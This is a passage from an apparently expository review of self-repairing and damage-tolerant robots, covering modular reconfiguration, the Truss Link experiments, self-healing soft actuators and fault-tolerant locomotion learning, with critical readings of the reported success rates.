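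| Modules | Share destroyed | Trials in which all survivors reconnected | Average share of survivors in the largest piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87% / 85% | 96% / 96% |
| 10 | 30% | 45% / 51% | 85% / 85% |
| 160 | 10% | 37% / 25% | 98% / 98% |
| 160 | 30% | 1% / 0% | 93% / 88% |

For large structures, the two measures give very different impressions. When a branching structure of 160 modules loses 30% of them, an average of about 104 of the 112 survivors end up in one piece and eight are stranded. Before the repair, the largest piece contained only about 26% of the survivors. Whether this repair is enough depends on what the stranded modules carried. Damage in one place is easier to repair. When 20% of the modules in the same kind of structure failed, all survivors reconnected in 38% of trials if the damage was in a single patch, compared with 10% if it was scattered.

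Sikka and colleagues found no earlier method that they could readily compare with theirs, so their only baseline is their own method without the directional information in the distress signal. When modules picked their pivots at random instead, full reconnection fell from 38% to 33% in branching structures and from 33% to 27% in dense ones, so direction contributes only about five percentage points. Random exploration seems to matter more in dense structures, where allowing it raised reconnection from about 18% to 34%.

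The method's second phase improved the match to the original shape by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, because a module that has become an essential link can't move away without splitting the spacecraft again. The repaired spacecraft is therefore connected but has a different shape, which needs its own safety check.

### Repair while the robot keeps moving

A robot in a radioactive building or under unstable rubble may not be able to stop for repairs. In *Self-Assembly and Self-Repair during Motion with Modular Robots*, Peck, Timmis and Tyrrell (2022) investigated whether a group of wheeled modules could replace a failed member while the rest kept driving. Each module, developed at the University of York, can drive in any direction and has four docking ports.

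Modules treat a neighbour as failed if it sends them no messages for six seconds. Each of the failed module's neighbours has a copy of the list of intended connections and uses it to work out its own role. The neighbour on the leader's side releases the failed module and signals for a replacement. On the far side, the largest connected group drags the failed module away, drops it and returns to dock with the replacement. A simpler strategy breaks everything beyond the failed module into single modules and recruits new ones from whichever robots are nearby.

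The researchers simulated 16 failure cases across seven structures, with 100 runs of each strategy in each case. The robot had to complete its repair and cross a finish line 10 metres away within 20 minutes.

| Strategy | Main group during repair | Runs finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Break up and recruit again | Stops | 37% |
| Break up and recruit again | Keeps moving | 90% |
| Keep connected groups together | Stops | 72% |
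| Keep connected groups together | Keeps moving | 68% |
| Keep groups together and change leader where useful | Keeps moving | 76% |

Repairing while moving saved time on the whole task. Among robots that kept their groups together, a stationary repair had a 60% to 92% chance of taking longer than a moving one, depending on the case. This comparison appears to include only runs that finished, so it favours a strategy that is fast when it works but fails more often.

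Repair was quickest when the robot stood still and kept its groups together, but the moving robot saved time because it covered distance during the repair. In one ten-module structure, movement cut the completion rate from 91% to 53%. Peck and colleagues say the strategy's main weakness is that the detached group had to find its way back to a moving target.

Keeping groups together, the more elaborate approach, also had less of an advantage than one might expect. For robots that kept moving, it was significantly faster than breaking up in only seven of the 16 cases, and it finished less often overall. But the break-up strategy had plenty of spare modules to recruit, because each simulated arena contained 30 robots and the structures used between seven and 15 of them. A robot with two spares on a remote site might do better to keep its groups together.

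The hardware trial used four modules and could not complete the repair. A person placed the modules and pressed a switch to make one of them fail. The others detected the failure, selected a new leader and took up their roles without help. However, the two modules assigned to remove the failed one were too weak to drag it while its wheels were stopped. The researchers changed the software so that the failed module could still respond to drive commands, but it did so only some of the time. The new leader did retreat and begin recruiting. The trial supports the claims about failure detection and role assignment. It did not test the return of a detached group, which caused the most trouble in simulation and remains untested on real modules.

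### Conditions missing from the simulations

Connectors are much more reliable in these simulations than in practice. In the York simulation, docking hooks lock instantly. In the spacecraft simulation, when a pivot doesn't settle properly, the software reverses it or snaps the module to the nearest grid position. Neither simulation appears to include connector wear, although repair uses connectors heavily. A 160-module spacecraft with 10% damage makes about 200 pivots on average to repair itself, and each pivot breaks and makes connections. For a 90% chance that all 200 succeed at the first attempt, no more than about one pivot in 1,900 can fail.

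Real docking is far from that level. Modules in the York hardware trial docked with a moving partner in 20 of 26 attempts. At that rate, the chance of seven successful dockings in a row is about 16%, though a robot can often try again. Variations in the magnetic field caused compass errors of up to 10 degrees, so the researchers added random errors to the readings until the hooks lined up. *Exploring Environment Exploitation for Self-Reconfiguration in Modular Robotics* (Wyder, Bae and colleagues, 2025) also reports that robots made of extending struts have difficulty docking reliably in three dimensions.

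Misalignment can rule out a plan that works on a grid. In the seven-module example, module 2 finishes by dropping into a gap with other modules on three sides. Peck and colleagues did not attempt structures with closed loops, because one of their robots can't enter such a space and dock with several ports at once.

False diagnosis could be an even greater problem in large robots. Under the six-second rule, the robot treats a silent module as failed, but the infrared links on the real modules were unreliable. Suppose that each module really fails once in 10,000 hours and loses contact for more than six seconds once in 1,000 hours. Ten of every eleven modules that the robot discards would then be healthy. Each unnecessary repair would also wear the connectors and might strand a group of working modules.

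All these methods also assume that a failed module goes silent or appears on a correct list of faults. *Line-Recovery by Programmable Particles* (Di Luna, Flocchini and Prencipe, 2017), which studies how simple units can re-form a line after some of them crash, makes the same assumption. A module that keeps working but reports its state wrongly is harder to handle. In the spacecraft method, a false distress token could draw healthy modules away from the real damage until they had used up their five moves. A false report of a working connection could be worse, because a neighbour might pass the safety check, leave and split the robot. Sikka and colleagues did not test false signals, but a loose fit between modules can cause them. In the York trial, play in the docking mechanism let the contact switches open while two modules were still joined, and some modules that had come apart still registered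 as docked.

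## Laboratory demonstrations of parts rejoined, replaced or healed

Real modules have to find, grip and release one another, steps that researchers mostly assume will work in the simulations. Since the 1990s, researchers have built modules that can do this. Most demonstrations are single filmed sequences with damage the researchers chose, so they are better evidence that a repair is physically possible than that it would usually succeed.

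### Early self-repairing machines

Fractum, the AIST machine from 1993, works by magnetism alone. Each unit rests on ball casters and has no moving parts. Its three electromagnets fit into gaps between the permanent magnets of its neighbours. Changing the polarity of an electromagnet pulls a neighbour in or pushes it away, and the right sequence of changes swings one unit 60 degrees around another.

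In *Self-Reconfigurable Modular Robots*, Yoshida, Murata and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten units formed a triangle, with an eleventh left over as a spare. The researchers then cut the power to one unit in the triangle. The others disconnected it and rebuilt the triangle with the spare.

Each unit carried the same description of the target shape, a list of the connections that belong at each kind of position, but none had a map of the whole. In a triangle of ten units, a corner unit touches two others, a unit along an edge touches four, and the central unit touches six. A unit with three neighbours matches none of these, so it is likely to move. The researchers supplied the target and the rules, and the units determined the individual moves.

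Tomita, Kurokawa and colleagues acknowledge in *Lattice-Based Modular Self-Reconfigurable Systems* (2015) that this method did not always reach the target when the structure was large. AIST's second method guided the units through intermediate stages. After a failure, the units could drop the faulty part, go back to an earlier stage and rebuild from there, though the group showed this only in simulation.

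Power was a more basic problem. Fractum's supply cables tangled whenever the units rearranged themselves. The first version of M-TRAN, a later AIST robot, took in power at one end and passed it from module to module, but lost too much of it along the way. Later versions carried batteries.

Tomita and colleagues also explain why a gap that is easy to fill on a grid can be hard to fill with real parts. Manufactured modules vary slightly in size, so the space between two of them may be slightly too narrow for a third. A technician can fit all the parts loosely before tightening them, but modules that join one at a time can't, so they need some elasticity.

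AIST had also wanted a three-dimensional version for space and the deep sea. Murata, Kurokawa and colleagues built two prototype units, weighing about 7 kg each, for *A 3-D Self-Reconfigurable Structure*. One could lift the other, and the connectors still closed firmly when gravity pulled them up to 10 mm out of line. Self-repair requires both abilities, but two units are too few to demonstrate the replacement of a failed one. The repair of a 56-module structure that had lost four modules was simulated.

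### A robot kicked apart and a replaceable brain

*Towards Robotic Self-reassembly After Explosion* (2007), by Yim, Shirmohammadi and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a two-legged walking robot built from fifteen modules in three clusters, one for the body and one for each leg. Screws held each cluster together, while magnets joined the clusters to one another, so a hard knock would tend to separate the robot at the magnets and leave the clusters whole.

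Someone kicked the robot in the midsection as it walked, and it broke into three clusters. Each cluster detected the separation when its infrared messages went unanswered. It used a motion sensor to turn itself upright, then rotated on the spot until its camera detected another cluster's light, which blinked a code identifying that cluster. Two clusters moved together and docked, with magnets correcting roughly the last centimetre. The pair then joined the third, and the robot stood up and walked on.

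The robot found its own pieces and put them back together without anyone steering it. The researchers had fixed the sequence of steps in advance and recorded the movements by posing the robot by hand. They considered only separated magnetic joints, so the method did not cover a motor broken in the fall. They do not report how many attempts they made.

*Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (Mathews, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) describes wheeled robots, 17 cm across, that grip one another to form larger bodies. One robot in each body, the "brain unit", makes the decisions for the whole body, and the paper addresses the loss of that unit. Ten robots took part in a test of coordinated movement, and eight in the self-repair run.

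The brain unit sends out a regular signal called a heartbeat, which every unit acknowledges and passes on. If the heartbeat stops, the units attached directly to the brain treat the brain as faulty. Units further away wait longer, which gives the nearer ones time to take over and start sending heartbeats. The researchers injected a fault into the brain of a Y-shaped body. The three units attached to the brain detached themselves, each became the brain of its own small robot, and the three robots then merged into a shape as close as possible to the original. When the researchers disabled an ordinary unit, the robot shed the part of its body containing that unit and attached two new ones.

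Here too, people had written the response in advance for that particular shape. Heartbeats also reveal only total failures, so each unit has to detect its own partial faults, using whatever method its designers choose.

A change of shape can affect how quickly such a robot reacts. A message takes a tenth of a second to pass between neighbouring units, and it may have to travel from the farthest unit to the brain and back. Mathews and colleagues' formula gives a reaction time of up to about 0.6 seconds for eight units in a compact cluster and up to 1.6 seconds for eight in a line. A robot that recovered by forming a longer body could therefore react too slowly to move at its old speed, even if every unit worked.

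### The Truss Link robots

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, report a wider range of physical repairs, including some that failed. Their module, the Truss Link, is a motorised bar that extends from 28 cm to 43 cm. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three can form a triangle or a three-pointed star, and six can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.

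Each end of the link has a magnetic ball that turns freely inside a cone-shaped shell. When two ends come close, the balls rotate until they attract, so the links can join at a wide range of angles without precise alignment. To detach, the link contracts fully, which draws the ball back inside the shell and weakens its pull. A spring pushes the ball forward again when the link next extends.

Separating two connectors takes a force of about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of five links. The connectors carry no power or data, which keeps them simple, but a link with a flat battery, unlike a Mori3 module, cannot draw power from its neighbours.

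In all the physical experiments, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, either moving selected links directly or starting pre-programmed movements that ran without feedback. The links had no cameras or motion sensors for finding one another. Wyder and colleagues define "robot metabolism" as growth without physical help from any outside system, apart from robots made of the same parts, so the definition allows a person to make every decision.

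#### Recovery after a fall

In the first repair experiment, robots of three shapes crawled off a 30 cm ledge, and the operator tried to restore whatever came apart. The researchers kept the drop low so that the links themselves would not break. They show one successful recovery for each shape.

The triangle often survived the fall intact because each link is held at both ends. In the successful recovery, one connection broke and the operator closed it again by extending two of the links. In one failure, the rear link came off completely, rolled down the slope and reattached in the wrong place, turning the triangle into a star. In another, the operator could not close the triangle before it left the cameras' view.

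The star was more fragile, since its links meet only at the centre. Several attempts failed because links were flung down the ramp or rolled out of reach. In the attempt that worked, all the connections broke, but the links rolled close together, and one moved into position about three minutes after the fall. The third shape, a six-link diamond with a tail, split into a triangle with a star on top of it. The operator had to move the star off before reconnecting the two, which took several minutes.

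The paper gives no total number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The slope helped in some runs and ruined others. A robot that depends on where its pieces roll needs either favourable ground or a way to search for them, such as the cameras on the Pennsylvania robot.

#### Replacing a "dead" link

A tetrahedron that carries a seventh link like a walking stick is called a "ratchet tetrahedron". In the second repair experiment, the robot lost this link and replaced it. Each link is programmed to contract and let go when its battery runs low, so a failing link drops off by itself. The researchers triggered this shutdown deliberately for the demonstration.

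The robot had attached itself to a replacement before the old link shut down. The old link then fell off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled forward and then to the right. This put it in position to lift the new link, swing it inside the frame and start using it. The robot was walking with its new link less than six minutes after losing the old one.

The experiment shows that the parts can carry out an exchange. The robot needed the slope to pick up the replacement, and the slope also carried the discarded link out of the way. Wyder and colleagues do not report how many times they tried.

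The robot had lost the link it could most easily do without. Without its stick, it was still a complete tetrahedron that could crawl and topple. Losing one of the six links that form the frame would have left it with an open side, and it might have been unable to move as needed to collect a spare. The automatic release could make things worse in that case, because the released link may have been supporting the others.

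#### One robot assembling another

The researchers also used one robot to help build another. This demonstrated growth rather than damage recovery, but rebuilding a collapsed robot would require much the same operation. A ratchet tetrahedron stood on a raised platform with a slot, while a triangle and a star, joined at one corner, crawled underneath. The upper robot reached down through the slot with its spare link, attached itself to the shared corner and lifted. The star's two free links then moved to the triangle's other corners, completing a tetrahedron.

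The magnets could not hold all six links, which weigh about 16.5 newtons, because one connection can take only 13.7 newtons. The upper robot, acting as a crane, had to rest its link on the edge of the slot, so the laboratory setup supplied some of the support.

Finding a workable set-up took 61 trials. After the last change to the set-up, the operator formed a tetrahedron in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Common causes of failure were operator error, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections. Automatic control might remove some of the operator's mistakes, but it would need sensors the links lacked.

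### When a repair is also an upgrade

Wyder and colleagues report that adding the walking stick made the tetrahedron more than 66.5% faster. They measured speed in body lengths per crawling cycle, and the two robots have cycles of different lengths. The tetrahedron covers 0.2674 body lengths in 36 seconds, and the ratchet tetrahedron covers 0.1979 in 16 seconds:

(0.1979 / 16) / (0.2674 / 36) = 1.665

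The robot with the stick moves a shorter distance in each cycle but completes more than twice as many cycles in the same time. The results below are for all four shapes on a 10-degree downward slope, converted to centimetres per minute. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around the average.

| Robot | Measured speed | Speed in simulation |
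|---|---|---|
| Single link | 9.7 ± 1.3 | 16.6 |
| Triangle | 2.3 ± 0.7 | 13.8 |
| Tetrahedron | 10.9 ± 0.3 | 13.4 |
| Ratchet tetrahedron | 18.2 ± 13.7 | 35.5 |

The standard deviation of the plain tetrahedron's speed is about 2% of its average, compared with about 75% for the robot with the stick. Within one standard deviation of its average, the robot with the stick ranges from 4.5 cm a minute, less than half the plain tetrahedron's average speed, to about 32 cm a minute, nearly three times the plain tetrahedron's average. If its speeds follow a normal distribution, it would be slower than the average plain tetrahedron about 30% of the time.

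Much of this variation arises because the faster robot tends to turn away from the slope and move sideways. The measurements also exclude sequences in which a robot got stuck on uneven ground or crawled out of the test area, so they describe speed only during successful movement. The ranking could differ over a complete journey.

A robot repaired with an exact replacement should behave as it did before, but an upgrade has no such clear standard to meet. A robot that accepted any change that raised its average speed would accept the walking stick. However, someone deciding how close people may stand, or how soon the robot must begin to stop, needs to know its highest likely speed and how far it strays off course. Tests of the plain tetrahedron would be misleading on both.

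Simulation would not have resolved this question either, because its results did not match the physical tests. It put the benefit of the stick at 166%, compared with a measured 66.5%, and showed the triangle moving slightly faster than the tetrahedron, although the real triangle moved at less than a quarter of the tetrahedron's speed. Wyder and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to friction. The simulated surface was hard and smooth, whereas the edges of the real connectors sank into carpet, and the real links had rough edges and slightly twisted motor shafts.

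### How much the operator contributed

To estimate what the links might do without an operator, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations of six links moving at random for 20 minutes each. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of runs. They deliberately started the links in the same area as in the physical experiment, which made such joins likely. A triangle and a star existed at the same time in only 9.2% of runs, so most of the diamonds formed by a different route from the operator's.

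No tetrahedron formed in any of the 2,000 runs, so the true chance per run is probably below 0.15%, or one in about 670. Wyder and colleagues argue that more runs would eventually have produced one, because an operator had succeeded with the real links. That success proves the shape is reachable, but it is weak evidence of how often random movement would reach it, since the operator was aiming for it and could learn from mistakes.

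Even the operator found it difficult to fold the diamond into a tetrahedron, which required a ledge and an obstacle to lean against. Over 37 attempts, the researchers adjusted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the final adjustment. The gap between this result and the simulation shows roughly how much the operator and the prepared surroundings contributed.

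### Materials that close their own cuts

Many soft robots move by pumping air or water into flexible chambers, so a small puncture can disable an otherwise sound limb. Replacing a module does not help with this kind of damage, but a self-healing material can close the hole if its sides touch and enough of the material can flow or form new bonds across the gap.

Terryn, Brancart and colleagues (2017), in *Self-healing soft pneumatic robots*, made a gripper, a hand and artificial muscles from rubbery polymers in which reversible Diels–Alder bonds link long molecules into a network. Warming the material to about 80 °C opens some of these bonds, so the molecules can move across a cut while the remaining bonds keep the part in shape. As the material cools, new bonds form between the two sides of the cut.

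The treatment takes hours in all, because the bonds keep re-forming after the material cools. The researchers reported that the actuators recovered nearly all their performance and that the scar was not a weak spot. But the material healed itself only in the sense that it needed no glue or patch. People made the cuts, knew where they were and supplied the heat.

In *Intelligent Self-Healing Artificial Muscle*, Krings, McManigal and Markvicka (2025) built an artificial muscle that detects punctures and heats itself to seal them. It has a layer of silicone containing tiny droplets of liquid metal. The silicone keeps the droplets apart, so the layer does not normally conduct electricity. A puncture bursts droplets and joins them into a conducting path, which a circuit detects as damage. The circuit then sends a larger current along the path, which heats the damaged area and melts a neighbouring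 layer of thermoplastic, a plastic that softens when hot and hardens when cool. The melted plastic flows together and seals the hole within minutes.

The conducting path would then remain as a permanent damage signal, so the circuit breaks it up with a strong current. Without this step, the muscle could not distinguish a new puncture from an old one. The system detects damage, responds and resets without manual help, although it has only one response, which its designers chose. It also needs a working power supply, and a molten patch presumably can't bear much load until it cools.

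Researchers usually measure healing by dividing the strength of a healed sample by that of an undamaged one. If a new strip breaks at 10 newtons and a healed strip at 9, the material has recovered 90% of its strength. This figure applies only to the type of cut, temperature and healing time in the test. Sealing a leak is easier than restoring strength, because a patch may hold the muscle's normal pressure and still tear sooner than the material around it. A robot that relies on healing needs tests of both sealing and strength, preferably after repeated damage in the same place.

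### Who made the decisions

The table shows how people and machines divided the work in the modular demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Who detected the damage | Who chose the repair | Who carried it out | Attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractum loses one of its units (Yoshida and colleagues) | The other units, after researchers cut the power | The units, using a target and rules from the researchers | The units | One sequence, no success rate |
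| Walking robot kicked apart (Yim and colleagues) | The separated clusters | Researchers, in a program written beforehand | The clusters | One sequence, no success rate |
| Merged robots lose a brain unit, then a body unit (Mathews and colleagues) | The neighbouring units, after researchers injected the faults | Researchers, in rules written for that shape | The units | One run with two faults, no success rate |
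| Truss Links recover their shape after a fall (Wyder and colleagues) | The operator | The operator | The links, under the operator's control | One success shown for each of three shapes; several failures, no total |
| Truss Links replace a "dead" link (Wyder and colleagues) | Nobody; the researchers triggered the shutdown | The operator | The links, under the operator's control and on a slope | One success, no total |
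| One Truss Link robot helps to assemble another (Wyder and colleagues) | No damage to detect | The operator | The links, under the operator's control and with a slotted platform | Three successes in ten after the last change to the set-up |

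## Damage trials of robots that learn to move with a broken body

A robot with no spare part within reach may still be able to compensate for damage by changing how it moves. Because the damage stays in place, researchers can remove a leg, run the same recovery forty times and count how often it works. Some of the evidence on compensation is therefore statistical, whereas most demonstrations of rejoining and replacement are single filmed sequences.

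The methods differ in when the robot learns. After damage, a robot can work out what has happened to its body and plan its movements accordingly, test movements that its designers prepared beforehand, or run a policy already trained on similar faults in simulation.

### Inferring the shape of a damaged body

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, gave a four-legged robot a self-model, an internal simulation of its own body that it can correct from experience. The robot had to infer how its parts fitted together from what its sensors registered when its motors turned. The procedure runs as follows:

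1. The robot makes a movement and records the sensor readings, such as how far its body tilts.
2. Software generates several rival models of the body and adjusts each one until it would have produced roughly those readings.
3. The software searches for the movement on which the rival models disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software revises or drops the models that predicted it badly. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
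5. The software uses the best surviving model to search for a gait in simulation, and the robot tries that gait on the ground.

The third step saves a lot of physical testing. Suppose one model has a front-left leg that ends at the knee, while another has a whole leg attached further back. If both predict a tilt of about 5 degrees when that leg pushes down, testing the push would not help to choose between them. If the first predicts 4 degrees and the second 15 when the opposite leg lifts, a measured tilt of 14 degrees would be strong evidence for the second model.

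When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models and generated a different gait. People chose the damage and the goal of moving forward, and the software chose the test movements and the gait.

A self-model gives an engineer something close to a diagnosis, and the robot can use it to plan other tasks. But it can represent only the kinds of damage its format allows. If the software can vary the length and position of the parts but not the friction in a joint, a seized bearing may show up as a leg of the wrong shape. The resulting gait might still work, but a repairer who relied on the model would look for the wrong fault.

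### Trial and error from a map of gaits

Cully and colleagues built a six-legged robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, depends on a large collection of gaits that software prepares before the robot is deployed.

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each gait. Each number can take 21 values, which allows about 4 × 10^47 gaits, nearly all of them useless. To find the useful ones, the software sorts gaits by the share of time each of the six legs spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This gives 5^6 = 15,625 types of gait, and the software keeps the fastest gait it finds of each type.

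The search starts with 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes some of its numbers at random and simulates the result. It adds the new gait to the map if it is the first of its type or faster than the stored gait of that type. Cully and colleagues ran this loop 40 million times for each map, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. Each finished map held about 13,000 gaits.

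The simulation covers only the intact robot, so nobody has to predict how it will break. Instead, the method relies on having a variety of gaits in its map. If a middle leg comes off, the map already contains fast gaits that hardly use that leg.

#### Updating the map

After damage, the robot tries the gait with the best predicted speed, walks for five seconds and measures how far it went. A Gaussian process then corrects the predictions for the whole map. This is a statistical model in which a result for one gait changes the estimates for other gaits according to how similar they are. The corrected prediction for a gait x is

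μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

Here P(x) is the simulated speed of gait x, m lists the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far, and p lists their simulated speeds. The vector k holds the similarity of x to each tested gait. The matrix K holds the similarities among the tested gaits, with a small allowance for measurement noise, and prevents two nearly identical tests from counting as independent evidence.

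With the similarity function that Cully and colleagues used, two gaits have a similarity of 0.75 if the only difference is that one leg spends an extra quarter of the time on the ground. If that leg is always on the ground in one gait and never in the other, the similarity is 0.06.

Suppose the first gait reaches 0.30 metres per second in simulation but only 0.05 on the damaged robot, a shortfall of 0.25. The estimate for a close neighbour with a simulated speed of 0.28 then drops to about 0.28 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.09, while the estimate for a very different gait drops only from 0.26 to about 0.24. Because one bad result lowers the estimates for all similar gaits, the robot tries something different next. The software also adds a small bonus for uncertainty when choosing a gait, so that it doesn't ignore unexplored parts of the map.

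The robot stops searching when a gait it has tested reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted. At the start of this example, that threshold was 0.27 metres per second. If the second gait reaches 0.23 and the highest remaining prediction is 0.25, the threshold has fallen to 0.225 and the search ends.

#### Results on the real robot

The researchers tested six conditions with eight independently generated maps, running each combination five times, for 40 runs per condition and 240 in all. The table gives median speeds in metres per second and compares them with the speeds of a standard hand-designed tripod gait.

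| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search | Share of the best undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

In the four damaged conditions, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Nine out of ten recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

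The new gaits were three to seven times as fast as the standard one, as Cully and colleagues emphasise, but the standard gait needs six working legs and is therefore easy to beat on a damaged robot. The damaged robot lost between a quarter and nearly half of the speed that the same method achieved on the intact body.

The robot measured its own progress with a depth camera, so, unlike the JetHexa, it did not need a motion-tracking system in the room. People inflicted the damage and defined what counted as good performance. In the published design, a user also sets how far performance must drop before the robot starts a search.

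#### Damage outside the map

The same researchers tested an eight-joint arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They gave it 14 different faults, mostly stuck or misaligned joints, and ran 15 trials of the method on each. LORIA's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, written for the paper's publication in 2015, claims that the arm always found a way to do the task. The researchers' manuscript reports success in every trial for twelve of the faults but in only 60% and 80% of trials for the other two, which amounts to nine failures in 210 trials.

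In both difficult cases, the map did not contain the movements that would have worked. More trials wouldn't reliably help, because the robot can only choose from the movements its designers' software stored there. The bin experiment also used an external camera to track the gripper.

A drop in performance is not enough to identify its cause. LORIA describes a visit for which the university had waxed the laboratory floor. The robot's usual gait failed on the slippery surface, so the researchers started the search, and a few minutes later the robot was walking again. The method is therefore useful for problems other than damage, but a robot of this kind could adapt without recording anything that would distinguish a slippery floor from a broken leg.

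#### When nobody resets the robot

Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) pointed out in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* that the best learning algorithms for robots needed the robot and its surroundings to return to a starting state after each trial. Somebody usually has to carry the robot back, and a robot at a remote site has nobody to do this.

One method chooses from hundreds of behaviours generated in advance, taking the surroundings into account while the robot continues its task. Researchers damaged a real six-legged robot in several ways and had it visit a series of targets in an arena with obstacles. The robot recovered most of its walking ability without human intervention.

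Removing the resets creates another difficulty, because each attempt starts with the position, speed and ground contact left by the previous one. A gait can do well for a few seconds partly because it started from a good position. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses this by running candidate gaits repeatedly beforehand to record how their performance changes after a short first trial. The software uses those records to choose gaits that should keep working. The final gaits improved in all three classes of damage tested.

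### Policies that practise with faults in simulation

In most recent work on four-legged robots, the learning happens before the damage. Software simulates thousands of copies of the robot and weakens or disables joints as they walk. It trains the control policy by rewarding it for following speed commands smoothly and staying upright. On the real robot, the policy or a companion network infers the fault from recent sensor readings, which might show that a joint turned two degrees when commanded to turn ten.

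A policy trained like this can respond within a fraction of a second and needs no trial gaits, but somebody has to decide in advance which faults to include in its training. Farghdani and Chhabra's planner for the JetHexa requires no training, but it needs a list of the missing legs and up to an hour of computation while the robot waits.

Three studies from June and August 2026 tested such policies on real robots.

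| Study | Robot | Faults in the real tests | Task and ground | Real trials reported | Were any faults new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravina and colleagues | Kyon, 68 kg | Sudden loss of power in one knee | Walking on flat ground | One sequence, no success rate | No |
| Turrisi and colleagues | Unitree Go2 | One hind leg disabled; both hind legs disabled | Rocks with one leg disabled; flat ground with two | One continuous demonstration | No |
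| Zhong and colleagues | Unitree Go2 with an arm | One joint weakened, without power or locked | Moving an object from the ground to a table | 180 | Yes, the locked joint |

#### A heavy robot that changes its rhythm

Much of the earlier research used small robots, which can avoid falling by taking quick steps. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, 2026) argue that quick steps work less well for a heavy robot because its motors have less strength to spare. Their policy controls how often the robot steps as well as where its joints go. During training, the affected joint begins with a quarter of its normal torque and loses the rest as the policy improves.

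Gravina and colleagues disabled a random joint on each of 1,024 simulated robots crossing stepped terrain, then followed the robots for 20 seconds. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. A robot with a failed knee often switched to walking on three legs, while one with a failed hip joint could still make some use of the damaged leg.

The physical test was much easier. The real Kyon had no system for sensing terrain, so the researchers set those inputs to zero and tested it on a flat floor. They produced faults by reducing the torque command in software. This is a fair imitation of a motor that has lost power, but a burnt-out motor or a cracked gearbox could also drag, jam or come loose.

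#### One expert for each fault

In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) train a separate "expert" for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. A fault detector selects the expert. In simulation, this system outscored a single policy trained on all four conditions, and its lead grew with the severity of the damage. Even with much smaller networks, it performed about as well as the largest single policy.

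A person steered the real robot with a joystick. The robot crossed rocks with all its legs working, then dragged itself back over flat ground with both hind legs switched off. The researchers restored the legs, disabled one hind leg and sent the robot over the rocks again. Crossing rocks on three legs is a demanding test, but one successful crossing gives little idea of how often the robot would fall.

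Turrisi and colleagues activate exactly one expert at a time, so recovery also depends heavily on diagnosis. If the detector confuses a front leg with a hind leg, the robot will use a gait meant for different damage, whereas a single policy could in principle respond to an ambiguous fault with a compromise. Evaluating their method therefore requires a coverage figure for the detector as well as a performance figure for each expert.

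#### Counting falls separately from success

The most informative physical trials are in *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026), which used a Go2 with an arm mounted on it. The arm raises the robot's centre of mass, and the robot has to lean when it reaches. To pick up an object near its front right foot, it would normally lean in that direction, but if the front right leg has failed, doing so may tip it over.

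A fault estimator in the software gives each of the robot's 12 leg joints a probability of being faulty. A second module changes the robot's planned tilt to keep weight off the damaged leg. In one test with a new fault every second, the estimator identified the right joint within about 0.05 seconds.

The robot had to pick up an object and place it on a table 50, 75 or 90 cm high. Zhong and colleagues ran 20 trials for each height and type of fault. They trained the policy only on joints with reduced or no torque, so a locked joint was new to it. Adding the three heights together gives these totals:

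| Fault | In training? | Trials without a fall | Object placed on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint partly weakened | Yes | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Joint without power | Yes | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Joint locked | No | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

The robot fell in one trial in six with the unfamiliar fault, compared with one in 20 for the two familiar faults together. The difference probably reflects which joint was damaged as well as how unfamiliar the fault was. In the paper's demonstrations, the weakened joint was in a hip and the locked one in a calf, and calf faults were already the hardest in simulation. If the 180 trials used the same joints, they can't separate the effect of a new type of fault from that of a harder joint.

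With the highest table and a locked joint, the robot stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials and placed the object in nine of them. In the other five, it kept its balance but did not place the object, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the module that restricts its tilt. They consider balance the right priority, and for a robot working near people it usually would be. But their claim that the method "guarantees" 70% survival in this condition is too strong, because 14 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%.

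The physical trials had no comparison group, so they show only how often the complete system worked. In simulation, when a joint lost all power, the robot completed an average of 81% of runs without falling, compared with 29% for an earlier controller with no fault handling. Without its fault estimator, the new method completed 53%. This is good evidence that knowing which joint has failed helps, at least in simulation.

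All of the faults affected a single joint. Zhong and colleagues have yet to address several simultaneous joint failures, or handling objects while walking.

### Legged metamachines and amputation

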